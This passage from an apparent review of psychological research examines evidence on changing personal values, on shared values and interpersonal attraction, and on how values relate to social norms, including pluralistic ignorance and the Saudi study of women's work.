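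Even if their estimate is right, the Cardiff experiments were small. With about 20 people per group, as in the experiments on cleanliness and curiosity, a comparison between two groups would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 130 people per group. Small experiments that produce significant results also tend to exaggerate the effect. In the last Cardiff experiment, students primed with a value showed more of the matching behaviour than the neutral group, by 0.88 and 0.98 standard deviations, almost three times the average that Weingarten and colleagues reported. Perhaps memorising for several minutes has a much stronger effect than glimpsing a word. But it would be unwise to rely on effects this large until someone repeats the experiment with several times as many people.

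### Moving one value and watching the others

Priming is supposed to leave a person's priorities unchanged. In a separate experiment, Maio and colleagues tried to change them. They had 175 students rank 16 values, four from each of the circle's four broad groups, and then showed them an invented ranking presented as the average for Cardiff students. For each experimental group, the invented ranking put one set of four values at the top and explained what kind of people hold such values. The students also wrote about why their peers might care about those values. A control group instead memorised terms from a passage about memory.

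Everyone then ranked 16 different values, so that students could not copy the invented order. The table shows how many places each group of values rose or fell on average, excluding nine suspicious participants.

| What the invented ranking favoured | Self-transcendence | Self-enhancement | Openness to change | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −2.60 | −0.13 | +0.38 |
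| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +2.33 | +0.12 | −0.31 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | −0.49 | +2.40 | −1.76 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −0.59 | −2.17 | +2.74 |
| Nothing (control group) | −0.06 | −0.25 | +0.18 | +0.05 |

In the first row, almost all of the drop was in self-enhancement, the group on the opposite side of the circle. Raising some values in a ranking always lowers others, but if the drop had been spread evenly, each of the other three groups would have fallen by about 0.8 places. The invented ranking had not suggested this pattern, since it placed the opposing values about as low as the unrelated ones. The result is good evidence that people treat certain values as rivals, and it is more direct than the correlations behind the circle.

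The experiment is weaker evidence that the students' values had really changed. They gave the second ranking in the same session, after reading, for example, that their peers cared about tolerance and the welfare of others. The new list included "broad-minded" and "social justice", so a student who wanted to agree with her peers could easily tell which values to move up. Maio and colleagues did not measure behaviour in this experiment or follow the students afterwards, so the experiment cannot show that a changed value changes what people do.

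### Self-confrontation

The feedback in that experiment was a version of value self-confrontation, a method that Rokeach and his students developed at Michigan State University from 1966. Rokeach thought that people have inconsistencies among their values, attitudes and behaviour that they don't notice. In his theory, if an experimenter points out an inconsistency that conflicts with a person's idea of herself as decent or competent, she becomes dissatisfied with herself and changes her values to remove the conflict.

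Most of the experiments dealt with freedom and equality. Students ranked Rokeach's 18 end states and then saw that other students at the university had ranked freedom first and equality eleventh. They also learned that students who opposed civil rights ranked equality especially low. The experimenter interpreted this to mean that such people care a great deal about their own freedom and are indifferent to other people's. A student who had ranked the two values the same way could then draw the same uncomfortable conclusion about herself.

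In Rokeach's main study, students who received this treatment raised their rankings of both values and became more favourable to civil rights, and he could still measure the changes up to seventeen months later. Some months after the session, the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sent the students letters inviting them to join, and more of the treated students than of the controls joined. The letters did not mention the experiment and membership cost money, so a wish to please the experimenter is a much less likely explanation here than in a laboratory.

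But the result does not isolate the effect of the value, because the treatment presented equality and civil rights together and came close to calling opponents of civil rights selfish. It could have changed students' attitudes to civil rights directly, and their rankings of equality only as a by-product. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to make equality more important to students without mentioning civil rights, then see whether they still joined.

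McLellan (1974), who worked with Rokeach, tested the effect of omitting each part of the treatment in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*. He divided 300 students among four versions and a control group, and measured their values again four weeks later. The full version gave students feedback about their own rankings, feedback about their peers' rankings, and the experimenter's interpretation. The other three versions each omitted one of these. Neither the version without peer rankings nor the version without the interpretation significantly changed students' rankings of freedom or equality.

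These failures are evidence against the idea that any discussion of equality in a psychology experiment makes students rank it higher. McLellan took them to show how hard it is to create even the appearance of value change by suggestion. But they are also consistent with people conforming to their peers once someone tells them what the peers' rankings mean. Hollen had more success with ordinary persuasion in *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*. A message changed the importance people gave to "a world of beauty", and the change lasted at least a month. Self-confrontation may therefore not be the only way to change a value, and a value with less political weight may be easier to change.

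Another hypothesis from this research was that people change their values only in ways that protect or raise their self-esteem. Grube (1976) designed a test of it in *The Unidirectional Nature of Value Change*. The Cardiff results are hard to reconcile with this hypothesis, because Maio and colleagues moved students towards authority and wealth about as far as towards honesty and forgiveness. The hypothesis can hold only if agreeing with one's peers is itself a source of self-esteem, but it would then rule out very few changes in values.

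Grube, Mayton and Ball-Rokeach (1994), in *Inducing Change in Values, Attitudes, and Behaviors*, reviewed the research on self-confrontation and concluded that it can produce long-term change in all three, but that its psychological mechanisms needed further study. Because Grube and Ball-Rokeach had helped develop the method, their admission about the mechanisms is more persuasive than their favourable conclusion about its effects.

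### A television experiment

The largest test took place outside the laboratory. *The Great American Values Test* (Ball-Rokeach, Rokeach and Grube, 1984) describes a half-hour television programme that used the same method. The presenters told viewers how Americans ranked various values and challenged them to think about freedom, equality and a world of beauty. One evening in 1979, all three network stations in the Tri-Cities area of Washington State broadcast the programme at the same time, leaving viewers there little else to watch. Yakima, also in Washington, did not receive the programme and served as the control.

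Two to three months later, people in both places received letters asking them to donate to causes connected with these values, such as protecting the environment. Those who had watched the programme without interruption gave more than those who had not seen it. As with the NAACP letters, the researchers could observe what people did at some cost to themselves, well after the treatment and without reminding them of it.

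The design has two weaknesses. First, it compared one area that received the broadcast with one that did not, so any other difference between the two could have affected donations. Second, people chose whether to watch to the end, and those who watched the full half hour on equality and the environment may already have been more willing to give to such causes. Measuring values beforehand reduces this second problem but does not remove it, because two people who rank their values the same way can differ in how willing they are to act on them.

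### Raising benevolence

More recent interventions ask people to do more of the persuading themselves. In *Dual Route to value change*, Bardi and Goodwin expect values to change less readily than attitudes because values are central to the self, but they also think people can partly choose how important a value is to them. They distinguish an automatic route to change, which priming might start, from one that requires deliberate effort.

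Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) combined the two routes in *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*. Participants did exercises about helping others, including persuading themselves that helping matters, while a control group did similar exercises about being flexible. This is a better control than an unrelated memory task because both groups reflected on a desirable quality and argued for it. The helping exercises made benevolence more important to students in the United States and then in Israel. In the Israeli experiment they also made students more willing to volunteer, and the increase in benevolence statistically accounted for part of this effect. In another experiment, the increase in benevolence lasted at least four weeks.

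The three experiments had only 142 participants in total. Students may also have volunteered because they would have been embarrassed to refuse after spending a session arguing for helpfulness. The four-week follow-up avoids some of that pressure, but it measured how important students said benevolence was to them. Their answers could reflect their memory of what they had argued for, even if they had not helped anyone since.

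## Evidence on shared values and attraction

After a few months at the community clinic, the nurse may notice that she likes her colleagues and that most of them value independence as much as she does. She may like them because they share her values, but there are other possible explanations. They may be kind and open-minded people whom almost anyone would like. She may have come to value independence more because she spends her days with people who value it. Or the clinic may attract independent people, so she has met few others there.

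The idea that values draw people together therefore covers three claims that researchers have to test separately. The first is that people like others who share their values. If so, someone who values tradition should be more popular with others who value it than with people who don't. The second is that people, whatever their own values, like others who hold certain values, such as benevolence. The third is that friends' values become more similar after they meet.

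### Invented strangers

Most of the experiments use a method that the American psychologist Donn Byrne introduced in 1961. *The Effect of Actual and Inferred Value Similarity on Interpersonal Liking* (Vione, 2016) describes it in detail. Students first gave their opinions on 26 issues, from God and premarital sex to western films. Two weeks later they received a questionnaire that another student had supposedly filled in, though Byrne had made up the answers to match or contradict their own. They then rated the stranger on six seven-point scales. Four of the scales, on matters such as intelligence and morality, were fillers. On the other two, students rated how much they would like the stranger and how much they would enjoy working with him or her. The average of these two ratings was the measure of attraction.

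Students liked a stranger who agreed with them on everything more than one who disagreed on everything. Byrne decided how much each stranger agreed, so the liking cannot have caused the agreement. He also based the strangers' answers on each student's own opinions, so the result does not depend on some opinions being more popular than others.

At first, agreement on important issues increased liking no more than agreement on unimportant ones. In two later experiments, students saw only 14 of a stranger's 56 answers, and Byrne and his colleagues suspected that the students were guessing the rest. When the researchers showed all 56 answers in 1968, agreement on important issues did increase liking more. Agreement on values may therefore increase liking more than agreement on films.

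In 1986 Milton Rosenbaum objected that agreement might not increase attraction, and that people might simply dislike those who disagree with them. This is hard to test because it requires a neutral stranger for comparison, and people tend to assume that strangers agree with them. Even highly prejudiced white students in a 1962 study expected a Black stranger to share 62 per cent of their opinions. If people start from that assumption, they learn much more from disagreement than from agreement.

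Rokeach thought such assumptions also explained much racial prejudice. He believed people reject members of another race largely because they assume those people hold different beliefs. In 1966 he and Louis Mezei had participants discuss a problem with two white and two Black strangers, all working for the experimenters. One stranger of each race agreed with the participant and one disagreed. Participants then chose two of the four to join for coffee or, in a version whose participants were applying for jobs at mental hospitals, to work with. They chose the two who had agreed with them, one of each race, far more often than the two of their own race.

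The social psychologist Harry Triandis had already argued in 1961 that race matters more when people decide whom they would accept as a neighbour. Both findings may be right, since having coffee with someone involves very little commitment. The job applicants discussed how to deal with difficult patients, and an opinion about that is much narrower than a value.

### Why agreement makes people likeable

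Byrne's explanation was that agreement is rewarding. People want to feel that they understand the world correctly, and someone who agrees with them confirms that they do. Other psychologists thought that a stranger's opinions mainly provide information about what the stranger is like. In 1974 Icek Ajzen expressed this idea as a sum over the traits that a person might have:

liking = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

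Here p is how likely the observer thinks the stranger is to have a trait, and v is how favourably the observer judges that trait. Ajzen threw a die to decide each of a stranger's opinions, then asked participants what traits the stranger had. They tended to like the stranger more when the traits they inferred were more desirable. On this account, people like those who agree with them because they think well of their own opinions, and so think well of anyone who shares those opinions.

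Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared the two accounts across 240 laboratory studies. Overall, the results favoured the information account. As that account predicts, agreement mattered more when it was on attitudes central to the person and when the information stood out. However, the number of opinions participants saw made no difference, which fits Byrne's account better.

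If that account is correct, similarity of values should have a strong effect on attraction, because people think values reveal how someone will behave. But the account also makes the first two claims harder to separate. If nearly everyone thinks well of honesty, nearly everyone will like an honest stranger, including people who share that value.

### Experiments on values

Vione notes that none of the 313 studies in the largest review of similarity and attraction focused on value similarity. She ran six experiments at Cardiff, with 775 participants in all, to address this gap. In the first two, she varied how closely another person's reported values matched the participant's. Participants liked the person more when the values matched, whether separate groups judged similar and dissimilar people or the same participants judged both.

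The other four experiments varied perceived similarity less directly, by describing someone's traits and letting participants infer that person's values. Two contrasted self-enhancement with self-transcendence, and two contrasted conservation with openness to change. Participants again liked people whose values seemed similar to their own. They also judged these people to be warmer and more competent, and these judgements statistically accounted for the link between similarity and liking.

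This is good evidence that learning about a stranger's values affects how much people like the stranger. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because people who like a stranger for any reason may then rate that stranger as warm. Even when Vione manipulated actual similarity, she told participants the other person's values. In ordinary life people have to infer these from what others say and do, and may get them wrong.

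People often read short descriptions of strangers in online profiles. *Navigating Friendship Formation in the Digital Era*, a recent preprint, reports two experiments in which university students read self-descriptions that expressed particular values and said how interested they were in becoming friends with the writer. The first experiment had 322 participants. The second had 451 and presented the situation as meeting someone online for the first time.

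In both experiments, students who held conservation, openness or self-transcendence values were more interested in writers who expressed the same values. Students who held self-enhancement values, such as ambition or power, showed no particular interest in writers like themselves. Writers who expressed openness or self-transcendence also attracted more interest overall than those who expressed self-enhancement. The experiments therefore support both of the first two claims for openness and self-transcendence, but only the first, that shared values attract, for conservation. The second experiment also found less interest in writers with opposing values, so Rosenbaum was probably right that disagreement repels people, even if he was wrong that agreement doesn't attract them.

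The exception may arise because a person who wants to be in charge has little to gain from a friend who wants the same thing, or because students infer from such values that the writer would be a selfish friend. The second explanation follows naturally from Ajzen's formula, since even a selfish person can prefer generous friends. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would have to ask students what they expected from each writer. It is also unclear how often interest in a written profile turns into friendship.

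### What happens when people meet

The review that Vione mentions is by Montoya, Horton and Kirchner (2008), in *Is actual similarity necessary for attraction?*. It combined 460 results from laboratory and field studies, nearly all from before 2000, and found that attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity. These averages make actual similarity look slightly more important. But the correlation for actual similarity depended heavily on how well people knew each other:

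| Contact between the two people | Correlation of actual similarity with attraction | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| None, as with invented strangers | 0.59 | 35% |
| A short interaction | 0.21 | 4% |
| An existing relationship | 0.08 (not significant) | Under 1% |

The correlation between perceived similarity and attraction did not change with the amount of contact. In experiments with invented strangers, people see a list of the stranger's opinions and almost nothing else. In a conversation, people also notice the other person's looks, voice and manners, and may never learn what that person thinks about most subjects. The high average for actual similarity therefore reflects how many of the studies involved no meeting.

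The low figure for existing relationships is harder to interpret. People who disagreed badly may already have separated, or never have got together, which would leave too little variation in similarity among the remaining couples for a correlation to appear. Similarity could still have helped bring those couples together.

In 1970, Byrne and two colleagues studied attraction in real meetings by sending pairs of students out for a soft drink. Students liked their partners more when they shared more attitudes. But the researchers had told each pair beforehand whether they were a good match. This may have led the students to look for similarities, or to like each other because an expert had said they should.

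Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013), in *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context*, avoided this problem by studying speed dates. About 11 days before the event, 187 undergraduates answered questions about themselves. Each then had four-minute dates with 11 or 12 people of the opposite sex and spent about two minutes after each date rating the partner. No one told the participants which partners resembled them.

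The researchers measured similarity in three ways. For actual similarity, they compared two people's descriptions of themselves. For perceived similarity on a trait, such as ambition, they compared a student's description of herself with her rating of her partner. For the third measure, they asked whether the two seemed to have a lot in common and similar personalities. Each effect in the table is the average increase in liking, in standard deviations, when similarity rose by one standard deviation.

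| Kind of similarity | Tests | Average effect on liking |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 26 | 0.005 |
| Perceived, on specific traits | 14 | 0.050 |
| Perceived, in general | 1 | 0.75 |

Only three of the 26 tests of actual similarity were statistically significant, and two of those three were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. A second analysis, which separated the two people's contributions more fully, found a statistically significant average effect of 0.020, which is too small to make a practical difference.

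The effect of general perceived similarity is very large for this kind of research, and probably too large to take at face value. Students rated similarity and liking in the same two minutes, and the liking score included an item about having "a real connection", which is close in meaning to having a lot in common. Someone who enjoyed a date may also decide afterwards that the two of them are alike. Perceived similarity and liking were correlated, but the study can't show which came first.

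It is also weaker evidence about values than about personality, because it did not measure anything like Schwartz's ten values. The nearest measures were two questions about religious services and traditional families, four about political conservatism, and religious affiliation. Similarity on the two questions about services and families had no effect. Similarity in political conservatism and in religious affiliation each had an effect of 0.04, which fell just short of significance. An earlier speed-dating study, Luo and Zhang's *What leads to romantic attraction* (2009), also found no significant effects of actual similarity in interests, attitudes or personality.

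Researchers disagree somewhat about whether traits closely related to values are an exception. Wang (2025), in *Integrating research on interpersonal and organizational attraction*, concludes from a review that people are drawn to those who resemble them in honesty-humility and openness to experience, and suggests that shared values are the reason. Tidwell and colleagues did not measure honesty-humility, but they found that similarity in openness had no significant effect on attraction among their students. The review is about traits, so its suggestion about values still needs a direct test.

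Four minutes may also be too short for values to matter. In *Domains of Similarity and Attraction in Three Types of Relationships*, Treger and Masciale (2018) asked 221 American adults how much they cared about 18 kinds of similarity. Similarity in political views ranked first, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it averaged only 3.7 for a new friend or short-term partner and 4.6 for a long-term partner. People seem to expect shared convictions to matter more once they have to make decisions together. A fair test of that would follow couples from their first meeting and measure their values before they had influenced each other.

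### Choosing similar friends and becoming similar

Suppose a survey in June finds that two classmates are friends and care equally about tradition. They may have become friends because they were alike (selection), or become alike because they were friends (influence). They may also have become friends for another reason, such as having a friend in common. An earlier survey in January would help, but if they were neither friends nor alike then, the two surveys might not show which change came first.

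Researchers deal with this by using a stochastic actor-oriented model, a statistical model of how a network and its members change together. It treats the months between surveys as a long series of small steps. At each step, one person may add or drop a friendship, move one of their values up or down a point, or leave things as they are. When the step concerns friendship, the model gives each available option a score:

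score = b₁ × mutual friendships + b₂ × friends in common + b₃ × same gender + b₄ × value similarity + …

The probability of an option is proportional to e raised to its score. For example, if befriending one classmate scores 0.5 higher than befriending another, it is about 1.65 times as likely (e^0.5). A second formula, with its own coefficients, governs changes in values. It includes how close a change would bring the person to the average friend. A computer simulates many possible histories and adjusts the coefficients until the simulated classes resemble the real ones at the next survey. A positive b₄ in the friendship formula is evidence of selection, and a positive coefficient for closeness to friends in the value formula is evidence of influence.

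In *Values in adolescent friendship networks* (2019), Kindschi, Cieciuch and colleagues applied this method to 73 adolescent networks. The pupils filled in a version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and rated how much spare time they spent with each classmate. The researchers analysed starting and keeping friendships separately, and concluded that gender and other demographic traits matter more for starting friendships, while values matter more for keeping them. This is plausible, since a pupil can see a classmate's gender at once but may need months to learn what the classmate cares about.

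The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is stronger than for the second. Pupils clearly preferred to start friendships with classmates of the same gender, while similar values made no significant difference to whom they befriended. Similar conservation and self-enhancement values did seem to help friendships last, but neither effect quite reached the usual level of significance, and there was no sign of an effect for self-transcendence. The analysis by stage also uses only 40 to 46 of the 73 networks, because the estimation did not produce a stable result for the others.

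Influence looked much stronger in the same analysis, with pupils' values moving significantly towards their friends' in all four broad groups on Schwartz's circle. But pupils with extreme scores tend to give more moderate answers the next time, partly because their first answers contained error. Since most pupils' friends are, on average, fairly moderate, this drift can look like influence. When Kindschi and colleagues included a general pull towards the middle in a model of value change, the estimate of influence remained clearly significant only for self-transcendence.

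At least some of the similarity among friends probably develops after they meet, though the estimate of how much depends on the model. A popular teacher who persuaded a whole group of friends could produce the same pattern without the friends influencing one another. Even where they do, the model can't distinguish persuasion from group pressure.

### Similarity scores that mislead

Researchers often measure how similar two people are by correlating their value profiles. This measure is misleading when most people in a population rank their values in much the same way. In the example below, Cora's and Dev's ratings differ from the population average in opposite directions.

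| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population mean | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Cora | 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Dev | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Cora minus the mean | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Dev minus the mean | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |

Compared with other people, Cora cares more about benevolence and less about power, while Dev does the reverse. Their ratings still have a correlation of 0.99, but it becomes −1 if we first subtract the population mean for each value. Centring each person's ratings on their own average, as researchers do when they score value questionnaires, would leave the correlation at 0.99, because a correlation doesn't depend on either person's average.

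Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The first, the raw score, reflects the fact that Cora and Dev both put benevolence above power, and two people who agree on that may well get along better than two who don't. But nearly every pair in this population would score almost as high, so the raw score does little to explain why Cora likes Dev more than she likes someone else. The raw score is also high for anyone with a typical profile. If people generally like those who put benevolence first, and most people do put it first, then raw similarity will predict liking even if nobody cares about being similar.

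Subtracting the mean removes this problem but creates another, because a correlation does not reflect how large the deviations are. If Cora and Dev had each differed from the mean by 0.05 instead of 0.5, their corrected correlation would still be −1, even though both would be nearly average. Deviations that small are mostly noise in a questionnaire with a normal amount of error, so it is sensible to report the distance between the two profiles as well as their correlation.

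Researchers who use the difference between two people's scores on a single trait run into a similar difficulty. Imagine a speed-dating event where everyone rates themselves 7 out of 9 for attractiveness and likes attractive partners. A partner who scores 7 is both likeable and similar, and one who scores 3 is neither, so similarity predicts liking although only looks matter. The remedy is to include both people's scores in the analysis:

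liking = a + b₁ × own score + b₂ × partner's score + b₃ × similarity

Here b₂ measures whether people like high-scoring partners regardless of their own score, and b₃ measures whether similarity has any further effect. Tidwell and colleagues found several significant effects of similarity, including one for physical attractiveness, only when they left out the two individual scores. If a study of values and attraction omits these scores, an apparent effect of similarity may just reflect a general preference for benevolent partners.

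### What matching software can predict

Dating companies have a commercial interest in the idea that they can detect compatibility in advance. Vione quotes eHarmony's advice that "shared values are more important than shared interests". To test whether questionnaires can identify a good match, researchers have to separate compatibility from how popular and how easily pleased each person is.

Joel, Eastwick and Finkel's *Is romantic desire predictable?* (2017) divides a person's desire for a partner into three parts: how much the person desires others in general, how much others in general desire the partner, and desire specific to the pair. Suppose the average rating at an event is 4, Dana rates her dates one point higher than other people do, and Sam receives ratings two points above the average. We would expect Dana to give Sam a 7. If she gives him an 8, the extra point is specific to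 the two of them, apart from any error in the rating. If shared values attract people, their effect should show up in this third part, because whether values match depends on both people together.

The data came from two speed-dating studies in which single people completed more than 100 measures of their traits and preferences before they met. Joel and colleagues analysed these with random forests, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees. The method can find patterns that a researcher would not think to look for, such as similarity that matters only to people with a certain trait.

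The program could predict, to some extent, who would desire others in general and who would be desirable, but no combination of the answers predicted which particular people would be drawn to each other. This is stronger evidence than the failure of a single similarity score, because the program could combine the answers in many different ways. A program might still predict this with different questions or data from far more dates, and attraction after four minutes is not the same as a happy marriage. But a company that claims to do better should show that its matches succeed more often than random pairings of equally popular people.

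A later study, *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2023), followed people for longer. In this preregistered study, 208 single people gave 7,179 reports on 1,065 potential partners they knew. Independent ratings of the partners' looks poorly predicted who was highly desired. In an interview with Nikos-Rose of the University of California, Davis, Eastwick took this to mean that people at this stage look for evidence of compatibility rather than compete for the most sought-after partner. If so, they find much of that evidence by spending time together, and software that has only questionnaires from before they met cannot observe it.

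## Evidence on values and social norms

Suppose everyone at a clinic stays until the last patient has left. A nurse there may stay because she cares about the patients, and would do so even if she were the only one. Or she may stay because all her colleagues do and would think badly of her if she left. An observer could not tell which until the others started leaving at five and she either stayed or left with them.

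According to Williams and Albert, values are the grounds on which people accept or reject norms. To test this, researchers need a definition of a norm that doesn't already mention values.

### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offered one in *The Rules We Live By* (2006). On her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it there, provided that two conditions hold:

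1. They believe that enough other people follow it (empirical expectations).
2. They believe that enough other people expect them to follow it, and may reward or punish them accordingly (normative expectations).

In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe the expectations that support a social norm as a first-order belief about what people do and a second-order belief about what people think ought to be done. People follow a norm when they expect that enough others follow it and think it ought to be followed, but how many is enough varies from person to person. A norm can also exist without anyone following it, if people would follow it but don't believe that others do.

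The definition does not require anyone to approve of the rule. It also excludes many things that everyone does. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but each would wear a coat anyway. Acting on a value similarly does not depend on what others do. Someone who values honesty has a reason to tell the truth even among liars, though Bicchieri concedes that extreme circumstances, such as a concentration camp, can break down almost any commitment.

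She uses the prisoner's dilemma to distinguish following a norm from benevolence. In this game, two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does, but each earns the most by defecting while the other cooperates. The table shows how three kinds of player would rank the outcomes.

| Outcome | Narrowly self-interested player | Benevolent player | Norm follower |
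|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Both defect | 3rd | 2nd | 2nd |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 1st | 4th | 3rd |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 4th | 3rd | 4th |

The benevolent player would rather be exploited than exploit someone, while the norm follower may prefer the reverse. Suppose each player values her outcomes at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from best to worst, and believes the other will cooperate with probability p. For the norm follower, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 2(1 − p), so she cooperates if p is above one half. The same calculation for the benevolent player gives a threshold of one quarter. Because of her value, she needs less confidence that the other player will cooperate, but she still needs some.

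In most games, a benevolent person and someone who merely follows a norm of cooperation would behave alike. To tell them apart, Bicchieri suggests an experiment in which the other player must do the opposite of whatever the participant does, so the participant must either exploit the other player or be exploited. If cooperating costs little, the benevolent person should cooperate, but the norm follower has no reason to.

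Bicchieri thinks people follow norms because they fear punishment, want to please others, or accept others' expectations as reasonable. Values can support a norm most directly through this last motive, since people may find an expectation reasonable because it serves something they care about. She argues that in large, anonymous groups, where nobody is watching, a norm survives only if enough people have this motive.

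### The view that norms express shared values

Functionalist sociologists hold that norms exist because they are useful to society. Talcott Parsons, the best known of them, wrote that norms "function primarily to integrate social systems". On this view, members of a society share certain values, and norms are rules for applying those values in particular situations.

Many norms fit this description. The encyclopedia entry *Social Values and Norms* gives the example of rules against harming people and their property, which protect the widely shared value of security. But it also notes that people admire some qualities, such as competence, without always requiring them, and that some norms, such as rules of dress, can be quite arbitrary.

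Other theorists also think norms are useful, but disagree about whom they serve. Marx and Engels thought a society's norms expressed the interests of its ruling class. Many economists and rational-choice theorists think people create norms to stop others from imposing costs on them. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, cite experiments in which groups escaped a prisoner's dilemma by developing norms of cooperation. These experiments show that useful norms can arise, but not that most norms are useful or that people approve of the norms they follow.

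To find out whether a norm reflects people's values, researchers have to measure people's private views separately from what they do and expect in public. The best-known studies that do this measure attitudes to one practice, such as heavy drinking, instead of general values. A gap between a norm and these attitudes suggests that something other than personal approval keeps the norm in place, but it doesn't prove that the norm conflicts with people's values.

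### When people misjudge one another

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where most members of a group privately reject a practice but go along with it in public, and each concludes from the others' behavior that they approve. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but take other women's veils as evidence of deep religious conviction. She also cites a survey of Oregon landlords in the early 1970s, who all said they would rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would.

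In 1993 the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published four studies of pluralistic ignorance about drinking at an American university. In all four, students thought they were less comfortable with drinking on campus than the average student was. If they answered honestly and were a fair sample, they must have been wrong as a group, because the average student's comfort is the average of their own ratings. One study found the same error when students judged their friends, so it was not limited to guesses about strangers.

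Another of Prentice and Miller's studies followed students' attitudes over a semester. Male students became more comfortable with drinking, moving towards what they wrongly believed to be the norm, while female students' attitudes did not change. The men's shift is a problem for the idea that norms express values people already hold, because their belief about the norm seems to have come first. But Prentice and Miller did not assign these beliefs at random, and a semester at university changes students in other ways.

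Students may also have understated their comfort with drinking because moderation sounds respectable. This would produce the same gap even if they judged their peers correctly. To rule this out, researchers need to make it safe to give an unpopular answer, or test whether correcting people's beliefs changes what they do.

### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

In Hans Christian Andersen's story, everyone praises the emperor's new clothes until a child laughs at him for being naked. Real groups often turn on the dissenter instead, even though pluralistic ignorance should be fragile. To explain this, Willer and colleagues proposed what they called false enforcement, in which people who conform insincerely worry that others will notice, and criticise dissenters to prove that they are sincere.

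In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. Each student saw ratings from four other tasters, all simulated by a computer, who praised A and rated B even lower than the vinegary C. After the student rated the wines, another simulated taster disagreed with them by giving A and B the same high mark. The students then graded everyone's skill as a taster. Half believed the group would see their grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous.

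Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 went along with the group and rated B below A. These students graded the dissenter below the tasters who had agreed with one another if their grades were public, but higher if their grades were anonymous. The other students favoured the dissenter in both cases.

Some of the 27 may have sincerely preferred cup A, since 11 other students preferred B even though the two were identical. But that would not explain why students graded the dissenter differently in public.

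A second experiment with 76 students replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless essay, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it in private gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4, while those who rated it in front of the group, after four admiring reviews, gave it 2.73. As in the first experiment, those who had praised it treated the lone critic worse in public than in private. In private, they graded the critic and the admirers about equally. This suggests they were unsure of the group's verdict more than convinced it was wrong.

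False enforcement works only if it convinces other people. In a third experiment, 45 students read about someone who had praised the same essay in a group discussion, and guessed what that person had written about it in private. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also given the essay's critic a low mark for competence, compared with 6.31 if the person had graded everyone equally. However, *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2019) points to cases in which audiences readily suspect that someone who enforces a norm has something to hide.

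The experiments show that false enforcement can happen, but not how common it is. The students lost nothing by criticising, and a mark for wine tasting is far less serious than an honour killing or a witch trial, which are among the cases Willer and colleagues hope to explain. False enforcement may also depend on doubt, since the students in a pilot of 18 ignored the simulated tasters who praised the vinegary wine.

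*The Emperor's Dilemma* (Centola, Willer and Macy, 2005) used a computer simulation to study how unpopular norms spread. A few true believers could start a cascade in which people who privately opposed a norm both followed and enforced it, but not if everyone in the simulated society was connected to everyone else. Two groups with identical values could therefore end up with different norms because their patterns of contact differed.

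### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The strongest evidence about misjudged norms comes from *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a field experiment with 500 married men aged 18 to 35 from neighbourhoods in Riyadh. The men attended sessions of 30, in which the average participant knew 15 of the others. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then paid the men for accurate guesses about how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

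A random half of the men learned the true number. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a mobile job-matching service for Saudi women. Three to five months later, the researchers called the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a day's work and let them choose between telephoning people from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Before choosing, a randomly chosen group of the women learned that 82 per cent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

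| Outcome | Without the information | Change with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Husband signed his wife up for the job service | 23% | +9 points |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | +10 points |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | +5 points |
| Woman chose the job in the malls | 18% | +15 points |
| Woman turned up to do it | 15% | +11 points |

These results fit Bicchieri's account well. Information about other men's opinions raised sign-ups only among men who had underestimated the others' support, from 21 to about 33 per cent. If the men had been acting only on their own views, the information should have made no difference.

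Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether men were hiding their real opinions. In part of the national survey, they used a list experiment, in which some respondents see a list of policies and others see the same list plus one sensitive item. Respondents report only how many items they support, so they don't reveal their view on any one of them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support the sensitive item. The estimate was 80 per cent, close to the 82 per cent who agreed when asked directly, so politeness to researchers is unlikely to explain the gap between men's own views and their guesses.

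The information may have persuaded a few men as well as correcting their beliefs about others. The effect was the same size among men who already supported women working, so persuasion can't account for much of it. The later results for wives come from what their husbands reported by telephone, and the sample was too small to show whether more wives found jobs.

About two-thirds of the men given the correct information still took the gift card. Some wives may not have wanted a job, and a man can support women's right to work but want his own wife at home. Misjudging the norm explains part of the gap between what these men believed and what they did, but probably not most of it.

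### When norms leave little room for values

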